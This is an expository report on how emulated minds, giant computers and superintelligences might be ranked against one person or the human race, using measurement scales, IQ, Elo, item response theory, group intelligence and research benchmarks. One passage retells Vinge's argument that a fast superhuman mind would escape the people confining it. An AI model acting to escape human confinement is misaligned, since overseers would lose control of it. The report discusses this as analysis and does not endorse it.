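# Measuring and ranking emulated human minds, giant computers and superintelligences against the human race

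## The minds to be ranked and the ways one can be smarter than another

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than any person. Writers on the subject compare very different kinds of minds with a single person or with the whole human race. These include a human mind copied onto a computer and run fast, a machine with more computing power than all human brains together, and a mind not modeled on a human one. One question is whether a faithful copy of one scientist's mind, run at 1,000 times its ordinary speed, would be smarter than humanity, and how one could tell.

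Counting hours of thought gives a quick but probably bad answer. In a calendar year, the copy does 1,000 years of thinking, while some eight billion people do eight billion years of it. But none of those people can spend 1,000 years on one problem and report back within twelve months. Whether total thinking time matters more than uninterrupted time on one problem depends on the task and on what "smarter" means.

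### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how one might copy a human mind. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model from the scan. This model, called an emulation, would be detailed enough that, on suitable hardware, it would think and behave essentially as the person did.

An emulation differs from a simulation in a precise way. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t. Given an input I, it moves to its next state by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

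No model of a brain would pass this test if it were read strictly. Small differences in the starting state grow without limit in a chaotic system, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics. They suggest a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. So two emulations of the same person, started together, will come to behave differently, though each will stay within the range of what that person might have done.

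*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between emulating a person and imitating one with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary model may write just like its author and still fail on anything unfamiliar, and intelligence tests rely mainly on unfamiliar problems.

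On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it if they had a complete record of its parts and the local rules by which they change. They might end up with a working mind and no theory of why it is intelligent. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a study of a society of emulations, argues that the owners of such a mind could copy it and change its speed, but could not usefully reorganise it beyond a few tweaks. Emulation would therefore make minds faster and more numerous long before it made them better.

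Emulating a human mind is still a long way off. The largest brain map to date, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone*, covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many, and they say that modelling it remains out of reach. Running a mind also takes more than a map. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons that steers a virtual fly towards food, stops it to groom and starts it eating. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and learning is largely missing. The lack of learning matters most here, because a mind that could not learn would gain little from a thousand extra years.

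### Weak and strong superintelligence

The distinction between a faster mind and a better one goes back at least to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would find a way out over some years of their own time. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at a millionfold speed is tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

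Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than faster thinking, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what else it involved. Instead of defining it, he gave the example of a dog, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The example is good evidence that speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another. It is weaker evidence that a mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's, and Vinge gave no separate argument for that.

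Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) on superintelligence made the same distinction, calling the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. His example of the weak kind was a person uploaded to a computer and run at 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain. The upload could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given time, and the outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor. He used the dog example again for the strong kind. Bostrom warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut, since people with enough time could in principle work through every step of any computable mind.

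In this report, a weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that outperforms people only because it runs faster. A strong superintelligence thinks better than people, not just faster. A novel superintelligence is a strong one whose design was not copied from a human brain.

### Faster, more, or better

The two grades don't cover a very large group of minds that are neither faster nor better than human ones. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and the collective kind covers such groups.

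A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That is generous. A cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which at this speed is about an hour and a quarter.)

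The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry based on Bostrom's book, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies and academic fields are the closest existing examples of a modest version. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace (2014), who ran a reading group on the book, pointed out that such organisations are an odd mix of clever and slow. Her example is the theft of some chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anybody guarding their own gum. The company made its contribution months or years earlier, when it worked out procedures and put someone there. Target would need far more members, or far better organisation, to become a superintelligence.

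Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture. It is a mind at least as fast as a human one and qualitatively much smarter, able to do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom illustrates it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it.

Grace explains the difference between speed, collective and quality intelligence by comparing them to baking. One baker can be better than another by baking the same cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. She adds that gathering many minds together seems less like a separate way of being intelligent than a means of getting results sooner or getting better ones. She also notes that it is far from obvious what ten times the quality would be, whereas it is clear what it means to multiply speed or the number of workers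 by ten.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes a mind's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach is the set of tasks the mind can carry out as it stands. Indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first creating another kind of superintelligence. Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually produce the others. If he is right, only direct reach can distinguish them in a ranking.

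### Time, computing power and two kinds of intelligence

When minds run at different speeds, a "year" can mean a year of clock time or of subjective time. Clock time passes in the outside world, while subjective time measures how much thinking the mind has done. The two are roughly equal for a person. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 8,000 subjective hours in an eight-hour day, or about four years of full-time work.

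That time requires computing power, which engineers usually measure in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power but around the same amount of memory, because it still has only one brain's contents to store. A machine with enough FLOP/s can still have too little memory to run a given mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain modelled with fairly simple neurons needs around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which is 100 trillion operations a second, and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end graphics processor of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but it held at most 288 gigabytes.

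Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power, from crystallised intelligence, which depends on the knowledge and conceptual tools a mind has acquired. Bostrom brought this distinction into the debate in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (1998), a mailing-list post replying to Doug Bailey, who had asked whether a philosopher in Roman times who tested modern people would take them for superintelligences. Bostrom answered that a gifted Roman child brought up today could do whatever people today can do. Her fluid intelligence would be about the same as theirs, give or take the Flynn effect, the rise in measured IQ over the twentieth century, so the modern advantage is mostly crystallised. He thought a present-day person moved into an age of superintelligences would be worse off than the Roman child, because no amount of education would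 close the gap.

The distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence, which Bostrom himself thought was not sharp, applies differently to each contestant. Much of what the human race can do is crystallised in this sense, stored in libraries, techniques and trained professions. A newly started emulation has only what one person knew, plus a great deal of time to read. Whether its speed also counts as extra fluid intelligence depends on the test. The emulation would finish far more puzzles than the original person under a time limit in clock minutes, but it would have no advantage if both had as much subjective time as they liked.

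### The entities to be compared

Four test cases and two human comparators go through every measure from here on.

| Entity | Definition | How it might exceed one person |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Emulation | One expert's mind at 1,000 times human speed | Speed |
| Million Copies | The same mind a million times over at human speed | Number |
| Giant Computer | 1,000 times the human race's estimated computing power, software unspecified | Unknown until someone specifies the software |
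| Novel Superintelligence | A strong superintelligence whose design is not copied from a human brain | Quality, and perhaps speed and number too |
| One human expert | A single person with an expert's training | (comparator) |
| The human race | All living people, scored in a stated way | (comparator) |

Fast Emulation is the upload Bostrom described in 1998, or what Hanson calls a "kilo-em". It is best compared with the expert whose brain was emulated, because the two differ only in speed.

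Million Copies does a million years of thinking per calendar year, one year per copy. Digital copying is lossless and includes memories, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes, so every copy starts with the expert's full training and blind spots. The copies will grow different over time, but at first they vary less than the people in any ordinary office. By the AI Impacts rule, Fast Emulation needs roughly 1,000 brains' worth of computing power, and Million Copies needs a million.

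Giant Computer is hard to rank because nobody has said what the machine does. Vinge described a possible future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and this machine could be like that. It could also run software cleverer than anything in the table. The case is included because people do compare machines with brains by computing power alone, and it tests how far that comparison holds.

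Novel Superintelligence has no number attached because, as Grace points out, quality does not come with a multiplier as speed and headcount do. It is defined as thinking better than people, so the remaining question is whether any measure can show how much better.

Early definitions of superintelligence compared machines only with individuals. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in 1965 of a machine that could far surpass any man "however clever", and Bostrom's standard in 1998 was the best human brains. Genewein and colleagues now reserve the term for systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. That is a much more demanding standard, though such groups are still not the whole species. The human race has no agreed score, and its place in any ranking will depend on whether one measures it by its best member, its average member or everything its institutions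 can do together.

The first step is therefore to choose a scale, because one that only puts minds in order supports fewer conclusions than one that also measures how far apart they are. The second is to fix a rule for scoring humanity before measuring any machine, so that nobody can adjust the rule to suit the result. Applying the available measures to each entity and comparing the rankings is useful only after these two steps.

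## What a scale needs before it can rank minds

People say that one mind is smarter than another, that it is much smarter, or that it is twice as smart. Each claim needs a stronger kind of scale than the one before it, and most measures of intelligence support only the first.

### Order, distance and ratio

The weakest kind of ranking is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of minds but not others. It might rank a chess champion above a club player but not rank either against a gifted translator. A rank order, or ordinal scale, ranks every pair. According to *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, a summary of the physicist's views, the relation behind such a scale must be transitive and asymmetrical. If A is smarter than B and B is smarter than C, then A must be smarter than C, and no two minds can each be smarter than the other.

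The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of scales in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it with minerals and temperatures. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. Celsius is an interval scale, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But its zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so 60°C is only about 10% hotter than 30°C.

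Scales differ in how much their numbers can change without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any new numbers that keep the order. An interval scale allows multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only the multiplication, as in converting inches to centimetres. Suppose three minds score 50, 100 and 400 on an ordinal scale. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would be equally valid, but the third mind would no longer score four times as high as the second. Calling one mind "twice as intelligent" as another therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no intelligence.

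Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* criticises the use of Stevens's types to decide which statistics an analyst may calculate. Whether a ratio of two scores means anything is a separate question, and only that one matters for ranking minds.

It is easy to write down a ratio scale for ability without measuring anything. The physicist Stephen Hsu, writing in Nautilus in 2014, describes how the Soviet physicist Lev Landau graded theorists from 1 to 5, with each class having ten times the impact of the next. Bohr, Heisenberg and Dirac were in class 1, Einstein was a 0.5, and Landau eventually rated himself a 2. Taken literally, these grades give Einstein about three times Bohr's impact and thirty times Landau's. But Landau had no unit of impact and no way to measure it, so the ratios only express his opinion of his colleagues.

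### Where IQ stops

IQ looks like a quantity, but it is a position within a human population. Test makers give the test to a sample of people, set the average score at 100 and make each standard deviation worth 15 points. A person's score is then

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. When they revise a test they set the average back to 100, so the scores of two generations can look the same even if the later one answers more questions correctly.

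The size of the human population puts a ceiling on the scale. The top person among 8.2 billion is a fraction of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which on a bell curve lies above roughly 6.3 standard deviations, or an IQ of 195. Counting everybody who has ever lived, which Hsu puts at about 100 billion people, raises the ceiling only to about 201.

The evidence behind actual tests runs out well before that. The second edition of the Differential Ability Scales, a test for children, allows scores up to 170. On a bell curve, about one child in 650,000 would score that high, but the test's makers compared only 3,480 children.

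An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above average. The bell curve gives odds of about one in 10⁷⁸⁴ for such a score, so no population could be large enough for anyone to hold that rank. Hsu nevertheless derives scores of this order from genetics. He estimates that some 10,000 genetic variants affect cognitive ability, and that about 100 extra favourable ones raise IQ by 15 points. A person with the favourable version of every variant might then be roughly 100 standard deviations above average, though Hsu doubts that IQ scores mean anything in that range. His calculation in effect replaces a person's rank among other people with a count of gene variants, so it can't be applied to a mind without genes.

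In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that if an AI somehow had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult but contain special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions. In *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) also considers IQ tests too anthropomorphic for judging bots, and favours tests that one could give to any kind of subject at any speed.

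### Two models that can run past the human range

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo invented for chess, rates players by their odds of winning. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. After every game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the result was unexpected. The formula does not refer to a human population, so a program can be 400 points above the world champion, and a better program can be 400 points above that.

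Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player would not change any prediction, so a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500. A 400-point lead is also not a fixed amount of skill that carries over from one contest to another. If A beats B in 60% of games, with no draws, A leads by about 70 points. If they play 101-game matches and count only who wins the match, A wins about 98% of the time and the lead becomes roughly 670 points. The lead grows because the longer contest leaves less to luck, not because either player's skill has changed.

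Elo also works only if the weaker player sometimes wins. If A always beats B, the odds are infinite, and so is the rating gap between them. When the international chess federation, FIDE, calculates tournament performance, it treats a perfect score as an 800-point lead, but that figure is only a convention. A better solution is to use players of intermediate strength. If A has ten-to-one odds against B, and B has ten-to-one odds against C, the model puts A 800 points above C even if the two have never met.

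That inference assumes that rating gaps add up, and they may not. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when they have a clear one. In a case like those the paper analyses, A beats B in 55% of games and C in 55%, while B beats C in 99%. A should rank first because it beats both opponents more often than not. But if each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 in total and B wins 144, because B beats C far more often than A does. The Elo ratings that best fit those results put B about 90 points above A.

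Some contests have no correct order, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which proposes ranking agents by letting tasks vote between them, notes that researchers have found such cycles among Go programs and in records of human chess. It also warns that near-identical players can distort Elo ratings, which is a problem for rating Million Copies. In the example above, if C entered as a very large number of copies, B's lead over A would grow towards 760 points, although A would still win most of their games. Anyone rating emulations would have to decide whether a million copies count as a million players or as one.

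Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, replaces the opponent with a task. In a common version, the chance that a mind of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the task separates stronger minds from weaker ones. Statisticians start from a record of who solved what and estimate the abilities and difficulties together. A task comes out as hard if able minds fail it, and a mind comes out as able if it solves hard tasks. With a set to 1, a mind whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 2.3 units succeeds about 91% of the time. This is the same curve as Elo's in different units, and its zero is just as arbitrary.

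The tasks must be ones that the mind being tested is certain neither to solve nor to fail. If P is the probability that it solves a task, the information its answer gives about its ability is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time, so it takes about 25 of the easier tasks to give as much information as one of the harder ones. If a mind solves every task, the best-fitting ability is infinite, and the test establishes only a lower limit. Rating machines above human level therefore requires tasks that no person can solve and that machines solve only some of the time.

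Both models also describe each mind with a single number. Item response theory does this badly when the tasks that are hard for one mind are easy for another. Critics of ranking say this is bound to happen with very different minds.

### The case against one scale

Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. He objects to graphs that show intelligence as one rising line, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the bottom and geniuses near the top. If such a line existed, he says, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but zoologists have no evidence for such a ranking. They have many measures for different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could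 do, but it is dim in most other ways.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), separates his premise from his conclusion. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author because they are better at every one of those skills. This is an example of dominance, in which one mind does at least as well as another on every task considered and better on at least one.

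Dominance gives a partial order. In the example below, the scores are invented and run from 0 to 100, and each mind has one calendar week for each task.

| Task | Human expert | Fast Emulation | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a new theorem | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Translate a novel | 60 | 95 | 0 |
| Hold a conversation | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Find 3,000 buried acorns | 5 | 5 | 90 |

Fast Emulation dominates the expert, with two higher scores and two ties, so no choice of task weights can put the expert ahead. The expert and the squirrel are unordered because each scores higher than the other on at least one task. A weighted average can still rank them. If the other three tasks share their weight equally, the expert leads until the acorn task carries more than 41% of the total weight, and then the squirrel leads. Dominance requires neither weights nor a single dimension, but it fails to rank a scientist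 above a squirrel, which most people would want a measure of intelligence to do.

Adding tasks to the list makes minds harder to rank. An extra task can easily upset an existing order, but it can't create one once each mind has beaten the other at something. If any task were allowed, almost no mind would dominate another, since somebody could always add a task that rewards an odd habit of the weaker mind. A reader commenting on the CITP post made a version of this objection, saying that people know roughly which skills a centre fielder needs, but it is less clear that they know the components of intelligence. A claim of dominance is therefore only as good as the case for its list of tasks, and whoever makes the claim should fix the list before seeing any results.

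Kelly answers the centre fielder example by predicting that artificial minds will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He adds that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so specialised minds must outperform a general-purpose one.

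The trade-off is real when resources are fixed, but it doesn't show that a machine must be worse than people. A general-purpose mind could be worse than the best specialised program at every task and still be better than any human at every task. The comparison with physical machines is also weaker than it looks, because a crane and a racing car are hard to combine, whereas one computer can store thousands of specialised programs and pick a suitable one for each job. Giant Computer would have plenty of room for these programs, though they may not have been written. Kelly may be right that no such system will exist, but that would be a prediction about what engineers will build, and "smarter than humans" would still have a clear meaning.

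If dominance comes, it need not come all at once. CITP points out that machines would pass people in one dimension after another, and for a long time each side would be better at something.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts that speed, brain size and memory are real quantities. He objects that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and that there is no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animals. Bostrom writes differential equations for the growth of intelligence as though it were one number. Davis grants that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but thinks the argument for a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it.

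One of Davis's examples shows how easy it is to make an interval claim without noticing. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse. Davis calls this true and important, and disputes only the inference that AI will cross the smaller gap sooner. But a rank order from mouse to village idiot to Einstein doesn't show how far apart they are. Comparing those distances takes an interval scale, which Davis has just said nobody has for animals. The comparison is probably still right in some sense, but anyone who agrees with it must be relying on something other than a measured scale, such as the number of tasks that separate each pair.

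Davis also argues that "all that running faster does is to save you time", because a machine ten times slower can do anything the faster one can if its owners wait ten times as long. How much speed matters for dominance depends on whether the tasks have deadlines. Fast Emulation and the expert whose brain was the model would tie on every task that the expert could live long enough to finish, unless deadlines put the emulation ahead.

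The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI argued that Bostrom's argument does not need a single number for intelligence. Bostrom himself wrote that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. MIRI also cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who based his case for rapidly improving machines on programming ability and a set of specific reasoning abilities, not on a measure of general intelligence. This reply preserves the argument about growth but does not provide an overall ranking, because one surface ranks above another only if it is higher everywhere, which is the same condition as dominance.

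### Whether abilities go together in other minds

A single number works better for ranking people than Kelly's argument might suggest. Hsu reports that memory, language, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and pattern recognition all correlate positively across millions of observations. A plot of many people's scores on several abilities therefore forms a long, narrow cloud of points. A person's position along the length of the cloud is the general factor, or *g*, which IQ tests estimate.

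This number is informative even near the top of the human range. Hsu cites a long-running study of children who scored in the top 1% on a test before age 13. By middle age, the highest-scoring fifth were six times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to hold a patent, and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The children's backgrounds may account for some of the gap, but the study is still good evidence that differences in score among able people are meaningful.

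*g* summarises how people differ, and a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. If a sample of people also included enough squirrels, the ability to find buried acorns would correlate negatively with nearly every other ability. Human abilities presumably correlate because people's brains share a general design and work somewhat better or worse as a whole. A person, a chess program and a mind that engineers have built from scratch share no such design.

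Emulations are the easiest case because, if nobody edits them, emulations of many different people should show the same correlations between abilities as the people themselves. Fast Emulation has the same strengths and weaknesses as the expert it emulates, so a psychologist could guess its untested abilities about as well as the expert's.

There is much less reason to expect the correlation in Novel Superintelligence. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not hold a conversation about the game. MIRI sees no obvious reason why a number as informative as *g* should exist for general AI systems, especially early ones, and expects such systems to specialise in some areas and neglect others. These examples and arguments do not rule out a strong correlation among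 some family of machines. But if many AI models improved together on very different tests, one explanation would be that their developers had given the better ones more computing power and more varied training data. A machine built or trained in another way could still have a different profile of abilities, so an examiner who found it superhuman at mathematics would have to test its other abilities separately.

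## How to score the human race

A claim that a machine is smarter than the human race could mean that it beats the best person at each task, outdoes everyone's separate efforts added together, or beats the best team anyone could recruit. A machine could pass one of these tests and miss another by a factor of a million.

### The best person, the sum and the best group

Suppose that person i would score s(i) on some task, and that a group G would score s(G) by working together. The human race then has three possible scores:

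best individual = the largest s(i)

sum = s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + ... for everybody alive

best group = the largest s(G), among the groups that somebody could recruit

A group can leave all the work to its most able member, so the best group can always score at least as high as the best individual. Otherwise, the three scores can differ widely. The table below assumes that a billion people can translate letters, that a typical translator does 100 a day and the fastest does 200, and that nobody can recruit more than 30,000 people for one job.

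| Task | Best individual | Sum | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a three-minute game of chess | World champion's level | No meaning, since ratings don't add up | World champion's level, with the champion playing alone |
| Translate letters for one day | 200 | About 100 billion | 3 to 6 million |
| Design a jet airliner in ten years | Fails | Zero | One airliner |

The airliner example shows why the sum of individual scores is a poor measure of what people can do together. If eight billion people each fail to design an airliner alone, their scores sum to zero, even though a well-run company can design one. The sum is far ahead in the letters example because that work splits into pieces that need no coordination.

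Fast Emulation's rank depends on the column. If the emulated expert is a typical translator, the emulation translates 100,000 letters a day. That is 500 times as many as the fastest person, a thirtieth of what a typical group of 30,000 would translate, and a millionth of what everybody could.

The best individual also differs from task to task. A chess champion might score 100 at chess and 20 at translation, and a translator the reverse. A machine that scores 80 at both has a better average than either, but it would lose to the champion at chess and to the translator at translation. "Smarter than any human" could describe this machine or one that beats every specialist at their own subject.

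In 2024, Morris and colleagues set out five levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do most kinds of mental work. Their standard is the individual person, and a system at the top level outperforms every individual. A machine slightly better than the best specialists would therefore get the same grade as one vastly better than them.

### A research field as the bar

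Genewein and colleagues start from that top level but replace the individuals with large groups. Their standard is the best that a well-coordinated group, recruited from all of humanity, could hypothetically achieve. The group can be whatever size suits the task, or it can rely on its best individual.

One proposed bar for superintelligence uses the example of tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would have to beat groups like this reliably on virtually all tasks that people care about, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

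With 30,000 experts, the group does 300,000 years of work, and the machine has about one calendar year to do better. Fast Emulation does 1,000 subjective years of thinking in that year, so it would have to get 300 times as much done per year of work as the group does. That is conceivable for a problem that one mind must think through from beginning to end, but not across virtually all tasks. Million Copies does a million years of work, more than three times the group's total, though a million copies of one expert may achieve less than a million different experts would. The definition lets a single superintelligence consist of millions of instances, so Million Copies would count as one contestant.

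The comparison fixes a technology date because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Without that limit, they could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the job. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to do this. The history of the 2010s gives their judgment some support, since by 2020 AI researchers had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent prose but was nowhere near doing a scientist's work.

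They also considered a definition that needs no date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it:

s(machine + people) ≈ s(machine)

This bar is higher, because people can often add something to a machine that already beats them. Eight years after Deep Blue's victory at chess, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of players and programs. People were not yet obsolete at chess, even though machines had passed the best individual player.

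Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition because it could set a much higher bar and because it invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still have to be involved for the machine to produce results they find worthwhile. The rejected definition does have the practical advantage of being testable. An examiner can give the same task to a machine alone and to the machine with a team of experts, but cannot recruit 30,000 experts who have seen nothing newer than 2010.

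### Whether groups think better than their members

Anyone who uses a best-group score assumes that organisation makes people more capable. If groups had a general ability like *g*, an examiner could test a group on a few tasks and predict how it would do on others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for such an ability by giving groups a range of tasks and checking whether the groups that did well at one also did well at the rest. Tests of this kind typically include joint pattern puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip.

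Their first study had 40 groups and their second had 152. In both, a single statistical factor, which they named *c*, accounted for about 43 to 44% of the variation in scores. That is within the 30 to 50% that the follow-up study *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* gives as typical for the first factor in tests of individuals.

The factor also helped predict how the groups did at a separate task. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the correlation was 0.52 for a game of computer draughts and 0.28 for an architectural design task. Squaring these figures shows that *c* accounts for about 27% of the differences between groups in the first case and 8% in the second. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking, while the members' average IQ hardly mattered.

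Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed partly or completely, while every attempt that involved Woolley's team succeeded. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.40. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

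The rival explanation is that a group's intelligence simply reflects the intelligence of its members. *High-performing teams* summarises work by Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ. But in the studies in Rowe and Hattie's review that measured individual IQ, average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with group performance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier meta-analyses had put the figure at 0.28, about the same as for *c*.

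So there is no reliable single number for a group, and it would be rash to give one to the human race. Even if *c* were well established, the evidence for it would come from teams of two to six people working for an hour or two. Nobody knows whether it would also apply to a research field over ten years, where much of the work is deciding who should do what. For now, a large group can only be scored on a particular task.

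Ranking groups against one another also doesn't show whether a group does better than its members. *Collective intelligence in teams* calls this question synergy and treats research on it as a separate field. The best-known contest between one person and a very large group was a chess game.

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team that anybody could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four teenage experts published recommendations, and players argued over the options on a public forum. The game lasted four months, with about two days for each pair of moves. Kasparov won on move 62 and said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

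The World played far better than its typical member could have. Kasparov was rated 2,851 at the time, and the Elo formula gives him odds of about 2,400 to one against a club player rated 1,500. The crowd's contribution to the World's strength is less clear, because much of the best analysis came from a few strong players, especially Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. When her recommendation for move 58 reached the voters late, they chose a move that hastened the loss.

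In this game, one genius beat 50,000 people organised in one particular way. That doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that one genius can outthink the human race, because humanity's best team would have included Kasparov and would not have chosen its moves by popular vote. The slow pace, however, helped the World. With three minutes for the whole game, there would have been no time for analysis or voting.

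### Problems that nobody had solved

Hypothetical groups can't take a test, but the human race has a record, which includes problems that people have tried and failed to solve. On such a problem, the best individual, the sum and the best group that has tried all score zero. A machine that solves it has beaten the race's record under any of the three readings.

A system can't outscore the human race on problems that people have already solved. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine within 24 hours, with no human input. This would be an extraordinary result for any one mathematician, because the problems came from fields as far apart as topology and statistics. But people had already solved all ten, so even a perfect score would only have equalled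 the human race's record.

Unsolved problems also have the advantage that no solution can have leaked into a model's training data, as *OEIS Open* (2026) points out. But the answers are hard to mark. Some tests use only problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check, which rules out most research mathematics. Others require a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

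*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, took the second approach. Bloom chose 68 problems, for their interest and difficulty, from 652 open ones that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each of five AI systems had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

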